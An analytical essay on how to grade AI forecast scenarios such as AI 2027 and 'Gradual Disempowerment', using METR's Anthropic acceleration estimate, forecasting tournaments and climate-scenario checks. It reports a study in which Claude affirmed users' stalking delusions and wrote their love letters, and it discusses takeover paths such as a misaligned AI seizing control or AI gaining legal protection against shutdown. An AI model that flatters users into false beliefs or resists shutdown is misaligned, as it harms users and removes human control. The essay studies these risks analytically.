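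Even an incident might not show which ending is coming, because the endings differ in how people respond to a warning. A better signpost would be whether companies and governments slow down afterward. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) describes an early test. After several hacking incidents involving AI agents in 2026, Anthropic's chief executive called for a voluntary global slowdown. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while Donald Trump and the head of the chipmaker Nvidia did not. Support for a slowdown is more probable if the slowdown ending is coming, but companies might easily express support and then keep racing, so the likelihood ratio is probably not far above 1. An agreement with inspections would be much stronger evidence.

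Counting correct items can also hide the one that matters. Another reader of the grading post quoted Alexander's review of researcher Ajeya Cotra's older forecast of when AI would transform the world. Her estimates of company spending and computation per dollar were close, but she assumed that algorithms would improve by about 30% a year, and the actual rate was about 200%. She would have deserved good grades on two of the three inputs, but that score would have been a poor guide to her result.

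### The reversal of November 2026

For most of the period after publication, the scenario's authors thought events were behind its timeline. On 10 November 2026, they announced that one important measure was ahead of it.

The main reason was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's researchers estimated that scores on Anthropic's version of a broad index of AI tests had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), as The Indian Express reports. They were confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training was not the cause, and guessed that AI itself accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Since 80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, their guess agrees with the 1.7-fold speed-up that Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) attribute to AI in *Q3.5 Timelines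 Update*. By the latter group's calculation, *AI 2027* doesn't reach that level until five months later.

Their forecasts of when a "superhuman AI researcher" will arrive changed a great deal. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI alone than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI. Kokotajlo had given it an even chance of arriving before 2029, and Lifland's median was about 2030. Now all the update's authors think it will probably arrive in 2027. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI capable of all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo had guessed that even by the end of 2026 it would be hard to be highly confident either way about 2027.

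The figures 65%, 75% and "five months ahead" measure different things, so they should not be read as a single series. The February and July figures combine many measures, including revenue and valuations. The November comparison covers only how much AI speeds up AI progress at one company. *AI 2027* could be behind on most of its items and ahead on this one.

The surprise also counts against the authors' own model. Less than three months earlier, even its most aggressive version, Kokotajlo's, had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up this large by November. To make new forecasts, Lifland and colleagues kept only the simulated futures that matched METR's estimate, which is a sensible way to apply likelihood ratios. The median date for the superhuman researcher in those futures was February 2027. But these are unusual runs of a model that its authors now think was wrong, for reasons they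 couldn't firmly identify. They therefore also used simpler extrapolations, which mostly gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028.

Outsiders can't check the evidence behind METR's estimate very well. METR acknowledges that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of what METR saw had several plausible interpretations. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that critics question whether METR can act as a check on a company whose cooperation it relies on.

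Even if METR is right, its finding may not bear on the later steps. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, points out that many people who expect superintelligence to arrive late already accept that AI may automate AI research. They doubt the next step, from a superhuman AI researcher to an AI that surpasses experts in almost everything, because it could require slow-to-collect data from fields outside AI. METR studied only the automation of research, and these sceptics would have expected its result almost as much as their opponents did, so it gives them little reason to change their minds about the next step.

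Naam presents evidence in the other direction in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, using data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. He finds that the length of real tasks OpenAI's systems could complete with 80% success grew much more slowly from June to October than *AI 2027* predicted. Real work is messier than a test, which could explain why scores accelerated more than usefulness. However, his critique uses little or no data from Anthropic, the company METR studied. He notes that Anthropic has not released comparable detail.

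In *Quickly, There's No Time*, a commentary on the update, Zvi says he thinks a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 is somewhat less likely than not. He also asks what anyone had expected a METR report from inside Anthropic to find, given what the companies were already claiming about their internal progress. This is a good question to ask about any signpost, because people who already expected an observation should have made most of the change to their forecasts before it arrived.

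### Two longer records

The World3 model behind *The Limits to Growth* can be checked against half a century of data, while the dispute over AI covers less than two years. Gaya Herrington's *Update to limits to growth* (2021) compared four of the model's scenarios with real figures for population, industrial output, food, pollution and other variables. Two fitted most closely. In one, the world has twice the resources first assumed, but pollution eventually causes a collapse. In the other, people adopt technology at an exceptional rate, and growth gives way to a milder decline.

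Decades of data hardly favoured one of those endings over the other, though they would be very different to live through. The model's scenarios stay close together until around the present, so a good fit up to now has a likelihood ratio near 1. Herrington's comparison was more informative about a "stabilised world", in which people deliberately limit consumption and family size. That scenario fitted worst, but it was already well known that most people had not made those choices.

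How well an emissions scenario appears to fit can depend heavily on when someone checks it. Raupach and colleagues reported in 2007 that carbon dioxide emissions since 2000 had grown faster than in even the most fossil-intensive of the IPCC's SRES scenarios. Van Vuuren and Riahi replied a year later, in *Do recent emission trends imply higher emissions forever?*, that a few years of rapid growth were weak evidence about the long run. With a longer record, Pedersen and colleagues (2021) compared four generations of IPCC scenarios with emissions since 1990 and found that the medium scenarios in each generation fitted fairly well.

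The choice of measure matters too. Schwalm, Glendon and Duffy (2020) found that total carbon dioxide emissions from 2005 to 2020 were within 1% of RCP8.5, a later scenario with very high emissions. Hausfather and Peters (2020) argued that people should stop treating that scenario as the expected future, because it requires a huge expansion of coal use that had become unlikely. Both can be right because the rival scenarios' total emissions had not diverged much by 2020, so matching one of them to date is weak evidence that the world will follow it to 2100.

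Climate modellers now routinely check whether scenarios have become outdated. The Integrated Assessment Modeling Consortium, whose teams model energy, the economy and the climate together, publishes criteria for comparing scenarios with the past and with expectations about the future.

| Check | What modellers compare the scenario with | If it doesn't match |
|---|---|---|
| Historical vetting | Reported figures for past years | It fails, because it is or has become impossible |
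| Feasibility, next five years | Announced projects and market outlooks | Moderate or strong concern |
| Feasibility, 2035 and later | General expectations about how fast technologies grow | Moderate or strong concern |

A nuclear power station takes many years to build, so a scenario with more new stations by 2030 than anyone has announced would raise a concern. Solar panels take much less time to install, so the modellers use market forecasts to set both a lower and an upper limit. Crossing one of these limits makes a scenario unconventional, but not impossible. A scenario that does badly on a separate sustainability check is undesirable rather than infeasible.

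A scenario neither passes nor fails on a figure it doesn't report. This scoring is better than the coherence ratings of the Turkish students' scenarios, where a vague scenario could earn a high mark.

Passing these checks is a modest achievement, because modellers can revise a scenario to match the past without learning whether its later decades are right. Failing them is more serious. *AI 2027* as written has already failed a strict version of historical vetting, because no model scored 85% on the programming test by mid-2025. Its timeline was stretched in response, which preserves the order of events but assumes that an early delay leaves the rest unchanged.

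### Does a good short-term record earn trust?

The parts of a scenario that resolve might instead show which forecasters to believe. In August 2021, Kokotajlo published a scenario of the following five years that anticipated AI systems reasoning step by step, sweeping American controls on chip exports and training runs costing $100 million. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, his co-author Alexander writes that someone who missed the date could take the scenario for "a somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history". How much this record counts depends, again, on how many other well-informed people expected the same things in 2021. Chip controls were probably a bolder prediction than expensive training runs.

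The best test of the general idea comes from a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute held in 2022. Experts and skilled generalist forecasters gave probabilities for events over the next few years and for catastrophes by 2100, including human extinction. In 2025 the institute scored the short-term questions that had resolved and found no clear relationship between people's accuracy on them and their long-run estimates of existential risk.

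Both groups had underestimated AI progress. For instance, the generalists gave a 2.3% chance, and the experts 8.6%, that an AI system would achieve a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which happened that July. Underestimating the speed of progress doesn't necessarily mean they underestimated the risk, or that the participants who feared AI most were closer to the truth, because someone can expect rapid progress and little danger, or slow progress and great danger.

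Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that people who expected human-level AI before 2030 tended to predict higher test scores for 2025. But two people can agree about the scores and still disagree by decades about when human-level AI will arrive, if one of them thinks the tests are a poor measure of progress towards it. According to Epoch AI, this is a crucial difference between Lifland and Mechanize, a company with later timelines.

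The tournament could have missed a weak relationship between short-term accuracy and estimates of extinction risk, because only a few years of questions had resolved and many of them concerned related trends. Short-term accuracy may still be informative, since a forecaster who is badly wrong about next year has probably misunderstood something. But the evidence so far gives no reason to prefer the extinction risk estimate of whoever has the best recent score.

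### How to grade a scenario fairly

Authors can choose their signposts in advance and state exactly how each will be measured. For the programming test, they would have had to specify whether a model may make several attempts. The AI Futures Project made a good start in January 2026 by inviting people to predict that year's test scores, revenues, uplift and public opinion.

Sometimes an author finds that a measure was poor. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) concede that nobody knows how long a task an AI would have to complete before it could replace a company's programmers, or whether any finite length would be enough. They added uplift and revenue as alternative measures. Improving the measures is sensible, but the authors should still report results on the old ones. Otherwise they could drop a measure whenever it started to count against them.

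Comparing rival scenarios requires grading them on the same predictions. Suppose a reader gives a 20% chance to a scenario in which AI advances quickly and 80% to one in which it improves and spreads slowly. Before 2025 begins, an advocate of each scenario states how likely the same three outcomes are. The probabilities are invented, but the results are real.

| Outcome in 2025 | Fast scenario | Slow scenario | Happened? | Likelihood ratio |
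|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's annualised revenue reaches $18 billion | 0.5 | 0.4 | Yes | 1.25 |
| A model scores 85% on the programming test by mid-2025 | 0.5 | 0.2 | No | 0.63 |
| One company leads by at least three months | 0.6 | 0.5 | No | 0.80 |

The ratio for the programming test is 0.5/0.8 because the outcome didn't happen. If the items are independent, the three ratios multiply to about 0.63, and the reader's belief in the fast scenario falls from 20% to about 14%. A report card that covered only the fast scenario would show one success and two failures, but it wouldn't show that the missed test score mattered more than the missed lead.

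Someone other than the author should grade the predictions and say what would change the grades. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) does this for an essay that predicted AGI by 2027. It rates three of the essay's eight major predictions as on track, one as clearly wrong, two as open and two as too early to grade. It also states in advance what evidence would reverse each verdict. The failed prediction was that open-source models would fade. The scorecard argues that this failure undermines part of the essay's geopolitical case, so just counting three successes against one failure would be misleading.

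An outside grader may still depend on the people being graded. METR could disclose that Anthropic had redacted evidence and whether METR's findings relied on that evidence. This is a useful protection, but readers still had to take the findings largely on trust. A grader who had less access and used public data might persuade more people, but would miss whatever the company keeps private.

Authors should date every revision and leave the old versions in place. The AI Futures Project published revised forecasts in December 2025 and in April, August and November 2026, so anyone can compare what the group believed at each point with what happened next.

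### Can the authors always postpone the outcome?

A sceptic could object that this record-keeping achieves little, because an author whose prediction fails can choose a later year. People have long made this objection to prophecies of the end of the world, and it seemed to fit *AI 2027* well at the start of 2026. HotNews.ro reported in *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră* (2026), a Romanian article based on Guardian reporting, that Kokotajlo had changed his mind. The authors had moved their forecast for fully autonomous coding from 2027 to the early 2030s, and their forecast for superintelligence to 2034.

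When an author postpones a predicted outcome, readers should become less confident that it will happen, and they can calculate how much less if the author gave a range of dates. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that an event will happen within ten years, with each year equally likely, and a 50% chance that it will never happen. If five years pass without the event, half of the first 50% has been ruled out, and the reader's belief that it will happen should fall to 0.25/(0.25 + 0.5), or 33%. After nine years it should be about 9%. An author who then announces a new ten-year window is asking readers to ignore this evidence.

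If the original window was a hundred years, five uneventful years would lower the reader's belief only from 50% to 49%. If the scenario gave no dates, a delay would not count against it. This is why a vague scenario can seem to hold up better over time than a precise one.

*AI 2027* is more precise than most scenarios, but its title is misleading. In a note added in November 2025, Kokotajlo and colleagues explained that 2027 had been their most likely year, while their medians were somewhat later. Alexander had already written at publication that Kokotajlo's median had moved to 2028. It is consistent to think that 2027 is more likely than any other year and that the event will probably happen later. If 2027 passes without superintelligence, this will count against the scenario, but less than the title suggests.

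The AI Futures Project has also moved its dates in both directions, rather than only postponing them. Kokotajlo's median for AI that can replace human programmers went from late 2029 to mid-2028 in the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), and the group's forecasts moved slightly earlier again in August and much earlier in November. But forecasts that move from 2027 to the 2030s and back within two years are not very stable, and returning to the original date doesn't show that the original reasoning was right.

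The November forecast also has an exception: it assumes "no substantial deliberate slowdown". That is fair, because the authors are urging companies and governments to slow down, and the forecast shouldn't count as wrong if they do. But several companies already support a slowdown in principle, and if no superhuman AI researcher has arrived by January 2028, the authors could point to any pause as the reason. They could prevent this now by stating how long a pause, at how many companies, would count as substantial, and how far their belief should fall if the forecast fails without one.

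The sceptic is partly right about an ending without a date, such as a permanent loss of human control, because no number of uneventful years can refute it. But the author can still date the steps that are supposed to lead there, and name observations that would be surprising if those steps were under way. If the steps keep failing to appear, readers can give up on that route, though someone may later propose another.

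## How well does the gradual disempowerment scenario meet these standards?

Nobody can wait to confirm that a loss of human influence is permanent, so judging gradual disempowerment requires examining the argument for it. Kulveit and colleagues start from the claim that economies, cultures and states have historically served people fairly well because they depended on people to function.

### Why institutions have needed people

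People influence these systems explicitly when they vote, strike, boycott a company or choose what to buy. They also have implicit influence, because a system that depends on human work can't neglect its workers for long. Kulveit and colleagues think that the implicit influence may matter more, and that AI could remove it without anyone deciding to.

In the United States, pay for work has stayed at around 60% of GDP for over a century, and consumer spending is around 70%. Most consumers have money to spend because someone pays them to work. If AI does that work more cheaply, they lose their wages, much of their say over what the economy produces, and the power to strike. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks, such as arithmetic, and left people to do more complex ones, such as deciding what to calculate. AI could eventually take over those too.

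Kulveit and colleagues expect companies to automate because their competitors will, and because copying an AI system is much quicker than training a human expert. Employers also have to follow rules on minimum wages, safety and payroll taxes that mostly don't apply to AI. If young people expect AI to take over a profession, fewer will train for it, which gives employers another reason to automate.

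The result could be relative disempowerment, the milder form, in which people may be rich from investments or government payments but direct a shrinking share of the economy. It could also be absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet basic needs because AI-run businesses outbid them for land, energy and raw materials.

In the argument about culture, ideas spread and compete. Until now they have needed human hosts, so an ideology that ruined the communities that held it tended to disappear with them. AI systems that write, recommend and consume cultural works could keep such an ideology going without a healthy human community. Kulveit and colleagues give the early example of "Sydney", a volatile personality that Microsoft's Bing chatbot displayed in 2023. Users and journalists wrote about Sydney, their writing entered the training data of later models, and a few lines of prompting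 can now produce similar behaviour in models from other companies. This is only a partial example, because Sydney spread at first through people who found it interesting.

States have needed people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Governments built schools and extended political rights partly because they needed skilled workers and motivated armies, and even a dictator needs police who will follow orders. If AI companies supply most of the revenue, and AI systems do most of the surveillance and fighting, a government can safely ignore its citizens. Protest is also less effective if the government can predict it and stop it early.

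These systems may fail to keep each other in check, because influence over one can help to corrupt another. The tobacco industry, for example, spent decades using its money to shape both laws and attitudes. Remedies can backfire too. If a government taxes AI profits and pays everyone an income, people regain their purchasing power but become dependent on the state just as the state stops depending on them. If the government regulates AI-made culture to protect people, it gains power over what they can say and read.

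The loss of human influence could happen without any AI system planning it, and it might be irreversible. Past tyrannies relied on people, so they could collapse or fall to a revolt. In this scenario, people lose their wages, their ability to strike, their hold over officials and soldiers, and perhaps their shared understanding of what is happening, so they have little left to recover them with. A country that holds back on AI may keep its human institutions but become poorer and weaker than its rivals.

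### Five verdicts

The verdicts in this table come from no published review, and another reader could fairly mark some of them higher or lower.

| Standard | Passage that bears on it | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Internal consistency | AI systems, "if successfully controlled, do not form independent power bases" | Consistent, but unclear about who is in charge |
| Causal transparency | The cause can be "individuals and institutions following their local incentives" | Good on why people would automate, weak on why they couldn't reverse it |
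| Coverage | The loss would be "global and permanent" | Poor, because it follows one direction of change |
| Correcting assumptions | Methods of aligning individual AI systems "are not sufficient" | A real challenge to a common belief, with an unknown effect on accuracy |
| Decision relevance | "the burden of aligning the economy is simply shifted onto the state" | Good for some specific choices |

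The scenario has a consistency problem with rulers and owners. A president who replaces disobedient officers with obedient machines gains power. Likewise, if AI replaces a company's workers, the profits go to shareholders, who are people with wants of their own. The argument explains why most people would lose influence, but not why the president and the shareholders would. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that AI will work too fast and on too large a scale for anyone to oversee, that politicians will rely on it for advice, and that some AI systems may effectively own themselves. These additions are consistent with the rest of the scenario, but they have less support than the account of lost wages. Without them, the scenario ends with a few people ruling everyone else, which would be terrible but is different from humanity as a whole losing influence.

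The incentives to automate are easy to trace, and a critic can dispute each one separately. The condensed version of the scenario in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* is even easier to follow, but it covers only absolute disempowerment, not the relative kind, which people would find harder to notice.

The least supported step is the one from reduced influence to permanent loss. *The many paths to permanent disempowerment even with shutdownable AIs* (GideonF, 2025) calls this step a "critical gap" in such scenarios, even though it is sympathetic work and four of *Gradual Disempowerment*'s six co-authors mentored the project.

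The scenario has poor coverage because nearly everything in it pushes in the same direction. It leaves out futures in which progress stalls but automation continues, people recover lost influence, or cautious countries do well. *Why do we need social singularity?* adds open conflict between people whose living depends on AI and people AI has displaced. The paper also describes disruption that begins before advanced AI exists because people expect it to arrive, just as a sound bank can fail because enough depositors expect it to.

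The scenario challenges the belief that people can lose control only to a hostile AI, and the belief that elections are the main reason governments respond to citizens. We don't know whether it also makes readers better calibrated. Kulveit and colleagues call the risk "substantial" and quote the AI researcher Andrew Critch, who estimates a 50% chance that humanity will gradually cede control to AI in a way that leads to extinction. A reader could easily remember this one person's estimate as the conclusion of the argument.

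The scenario could change decisions such as how a finance ministry shares out tax revenue from AI companies. Suppose the ministry can pay every citizen an annual benefit that parliament may alter, or give each of them a stake in a fund that parliament can't take back. If both pay the same amount, a ministry concerned only with poverty has no reason to prefer either. The scenario gives it a reason to choose the fund, which leaves the state with less leverage over the people it supports. Even a small chance of disempowerment could settle the choice, since the two options cost about the same. But the fund might not be enough. Kulveit and colleagues cite Millidge's argument that owning capital doesn't preserve power during rapid growth, as English landowners found when industrial entrepreneurs overtook them.

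### Would people let it happen?

*Why do we need social singularity?* faults gradual scenarios for treating society as passive. People interpret new technology, organise around those interpretations and sometimes fight it. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s. American screenwriters went on strike in 2023, partly to demand rules on AI. The paper adds that AI threatens highly skilled professionals, who may be better able to organise than earlier displaced workers.

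It also says that Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback that makes the problem worse. That claim is too strong, because they discuss regulation, redistribution and protest at some length. They argue that such resistance would weaken as AI spreads, because companies would use their growing wealth to influence law and public opinion, and states could suppress unrest more easily.

The historical cases fit both views. The machine-breakers did organise, but the critique concedes that their direct impact was often short-lived. The screenwriters had leverage because studios still needed their scripts, a dependence that AI might end. Resistance therefore seems most likely to work early, while employers and governments still need the people who are resisting. Conflict also does not necessarily leave people with more influence, since a frightened government might automate its police sooner.

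A related objection is that the scenario takes its social conditions for granted. *Why do we need social singularity?* calls this technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and society adapts. But the European Union protects workers more strongly than the United States does, and the Chinese government controls both deployment and public debate more tightly. Because institutions differ in these ways, the paper predicts several paths at different speeds instead of a single global one. A political decision can also fix a technology's path for a long time, as when the British parliament settled a costly dispute in 1846 over how far apart the rails of a railway should be.

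The best reply is that competition, rather than technology itself, drives the scenario. Countries may start from different places and still converge if those that keep people in charge fall behind. Whether they do depends largely on how far behind they fall. Voters might gladly pay 1% of their country's income to keep human judges and officials, but few governments could keep them if it took half. Kulveit and colleagues give reasons to expect strong pressure but don't estimate its size. A law that guarantees a human decision and an automated system that is too expensive to replace could each last as long as a railway gauge.

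### Would loyal AI systems prevent it?

If everyone had an AI adviser that was smarter than they were and reliably on their side, it could warn them of the drift in time. GideonF considers this possibility by supposing that engineers have learned to build "shutdownable" AI, which stops when asked and never tries to prevent being stopped. These systems also do roughly what their "principals" (the people they act for) want. GideonF then describes eight ways the loss could still become permanent.

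| Path | Why nobody turns the AI off |
|---|---|
| A few people gain all the power | Only a ruler or a company board still has the switch |
| People hand power over | They think the AI deserves rights, or would govern better than they can |
| A misaligned AI takes over | The method that kept earlier systems safe fails on a later one |
| The law protects AI systems | AI has a legal right not to be shut down arbitrarily |
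| AI-made culture changes values | People and their AI advisers come to approve of disempowerment |
| Shutdown costs too much | Daily life depends on automated organisations |
| A human veto is uncompetitive | Organisations that use it lose to those that don't |
| Coordination fails | Each principal gains by waiting while the others shut theirs down |

Some of these paths are better answers to the objection than others. A takeover by a misaligned AI depends on the safety method failing, so it has little bearing on a world of loyal advisers. If a few people gain all the power, some humans are still in charge, at least until they hand that power over. The last two paths are more troubling because they can happen even if every AI system obeys.

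Suppose two shipping companies would both prefer a world in which people manage ships, but either would lose its customers if it alone went back to human managers. A loyal adviser would correctly tell each company to keep its AI. The advice is good for each company individually, but following it leaves both with AI-managed ships, which neither wanted.

GideonF compares this to a prisoner's dilemma played only once. That may be too pessimistic, because companies and governments deal with each other repeatedly, can watch what the others do and can punish those who cheat. AI advisers might help them write and monitor an agreement, or find ways around it. Nobody yet knows whether better advice for everyone makes such problems easier or harder to solve, and much of the disagreement depends on this. GideonF's post, an early draft written to get feedback, shows that permanent disempowerment is possible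 even if AI is obedient, but not that any of the eight paths is likely.

### What counts as disempowerment?

In a comment on GideonF's post, David Manheim objected that people can only lose control they already have, and that nobody has defined what control they have now. Even if most citizens of a democracy want a company to switch off a data centre, they can't reliably force it to, because the law also protects the company. Power was also concentrated among a few people long before AI. If people never had the influence they are supposed to lose in the scenario, nobody can measure the loss.

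David Krueger, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, replied that technology for processing information and modelling people already helps to turn money into influence, with algorithmic trading and marketing as possible examples. He sees disempowerment mostly as a continuation of historical trends, whereas his co-author David Duvenaud would stress that things change once humans become redundant. Trends in the 2020s are evidence about the scenario if Krueger is right. But if Duvenaud is right, people could keep their influence for decades and then lose it quickly, so reassuring data from those decades would be only weak evidence against the scenario.

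*AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (Bales, 2024) offers more precise terms by distinguishing three senses of disempowerment. The paper is about AI systems that actively seize power and sets gradual routes aside, but the three senses are useful here too.

People are dominated when someone has illegitimate power over them, so a basketball coach who directs a team with its consent doesn't dominate it. People are incapacitated when they lose the capacity to build good lives, with food, shelter and friendships. Humanity is disenfranchised when it loses its influence over the decisions that shape civilisation.

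In relative disempowerment, people are disenfranchised but not incapacitated. They could be healthy, sociable and well fed but have no say in where society is going. In absolute disempowerment, they are also incapacitated. A government with an automated police force might dominate its citizens well before either kind of disempowerment is complete. By these definitions, a critic who points to rising living standards has answered the claim that people will be incapacitated, but not the claim that they will be disenfranchised.

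The terms leave some ambiguity. Bales counts the whims of a single human dictator as human influence, so humanity isn't fully disenfranchised while one person rules everyone else. A test therefore has to specify whose influence it measures. It also has to specify what they influence, because, as another commenter on the post, Vladimir_Nesov, pointed out, people might govern a well-resourced society of their own without controlling the larger civilisation of AI systems around it.

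Bales also explains why growing AI power isn't enough to show that people are losing theirs. Illegitimate power over someone disempowers them by definition, but one party can gain the power to do things without reducing anyone else's. A researcher who cures cancer becomes richer and more capable, and so do many of the patients. An AI system that designs better medicines might also increase what people can do.

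### Three signposts

The measures that Kulveit and colleagues propose include the share of GDP that AI produces and the share of major corporate decisions that it makes. Both would rise if people were losing influence, but also if they were delegating work to their own benefit, so a rise hardly favours either explanation. Rising wages don't count against the scenario, because in the paper's simplified model wages grow at first and collapse shortly before full automation.

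The signposts below are proposals, and each concerns something on which the two explanations disagree.

| Signpost | If people are losing influence | If delegation benefits them |
|---|---|---|
| Public spending, as AI companies pay more of the tax | It follows changes in public opinion less closely | It follows public opinion as closely as before |
| Companies that suspend an AI system after a serious fault | They lose customers permanently, and rivals stop suspending theirs | They lose some business, then recover |
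| What people think a year later of important choices they made with AI | They regret more of these than of similar choices made without it | They regret no more of them |

The signpost on spending tests the comparison with oil states most directly. Researchers could compare regions where AI companies pay different shares of tax revenue and check whether budgets follow changes in opinion polls within, say, two years. A war or a debt crisis can also make a government less responsive, so the regions would need to be otherwise similar.

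The signpost on companies tests whether a human veto is uncompetitive. It should count only suspensions that an independent investigator considers justified. A company that switches off a good system for no reason deserves to lose customers, and its failure wouldn't show that people had lost control.

For the signpost on regret, researchers could randomly assign people to make a choice with or without AI, so that the groups don't differ from the start. They should also record what people think of the advice right after they choose, because someone may like it at first but regret the choice later.

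Bad results on all three signposts would be a serious warning, but good results would be less informative if Duvenaud is right, because he expects the change only once people are no longer needed. In that case, the spending signpost is the most useful, since researchers could check whether responsiveness weakens first in the most automated regions.

### What conversations with AI show

The data closest to the signpost on regret come from *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), which analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic, and the other two co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*.

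They consider a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that the person's beliefs about reality are inaccurate, value judgements are inauthentic, or actions don't match the person's values. A transcript rarely shows what someone values or did afterwards, so they mainly measured the potential for disempowerment. Language models sorted the conversations by severity. In some severe cases, Claude confirmed users' beliefs that intelligence agencies were stalking them. In others, it wrote complete romantic messages that users seemed to send unchanged.

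Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe potential to distort the user's beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. The researchers found signs that users had adopted distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations, and signs that they had acted against their own values in 0.018%. These last two figures are probably too low, because people who regret following advice may never return to say so. If a chatbot had 100 million conversations a day, 0.076% would be 76,000 conversations.

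About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least a moderate potential for disempowerment, compared with under 1% of those about software development, which accounted for around 40% of use.

Sharma and colleagues also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe disempowerment potential rose, especially from about June 2025. It also rose within the riskiest topics, so a change in topics can't fully explain the increase. But users choose which conversations to rate. If better models make fewer simple mistakes, fewer users will complain about them, and troubling conversations will make up a larger share of the rated ones even if they are no more common overall.

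Users rated conversations that could disempower them more favorably than average. Ratings were also above average when users seemed to have adopted false beliefs, but well below average when they had acted against their values, since those users often expressed regret. Immediate approval is therefore a poor test of whether delegation benefits people. Companies also use such ratings to train their models, which could make the problem worse.

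The figures are approximate. The model's severity ratings were within one level of human ratings more than 95% of the time, but the scale had only four levels, so rating a "moderate" case "severe" would count as agreement. The conversations also come from one company's product, and the researchers expect rates to differ elsewhere.

Even perfect figures of this kind couldn't show whether a society is losing influence. If all of a country's citizens had accurate beliefs and acted on their own values, its rate of situational disempowerment would be zero, even if its government no longer needed their taxes or consent. Millions of people in another country might raise its rate by sending love letters that AI wrote for them, yet still be able to vote out their government.

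An effect shared by many people can also be hard to see in individual conversations. If an AI system nudged every user slightly towards the same view of a tax, no single transcript would look severe, but the combined effect could decide an election. Consumer chats also provide little evidence about companies replacing whole departments with AI, which is how people would lose most of their economic influence in this scenario.

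Sharma and colleagues suggest one way individual effects could become social ones. Before AI competes with people directly, teams of people and AI will compete with people working alone. If the teams are more efficient, they could win even if their work reflects human values less faithfully, and economically important work would drift away from what people want. Researchers could test this by comparing the work of such teams with that of people working alone, and checking which the market rewards.

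### What critics and events could settle

Critics can settle some questions without waiting for new events. Economists could examine whether owners would really lose control of AI companies along with everyone else, and political scientists could check whether oil states are unresponsive because they don't need taxes or for some other reason. Critics could also seek a clear answer on whether "Gradual Disempowerment" predicts a continuation of present trends or a sudden change. But they can't determine how strong competition between countries will be in 2040.

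Red-teaming, in which people are assigned to attack a scenario, is a good way to test the claim that disempowerment would be permanent. One team could play a government that wants to restore human officials, while others play its rivals, its AI suppliers and its voters. If the government's team found an easy move that worked on all eight of GideonF's paths, the claim would be doubtful. Finding no such move would be less informative, because the players might simply have lacked imagination.

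Partial resolution can show whether the earlier steps are happening. If AI companies paid most of a country's taxes and its government remained as responsive as before, this would count against the comparison with oil states. If a country lost control of its automated institutions and then regained it, this would show that such a loss can be reversed, at least at that stage.
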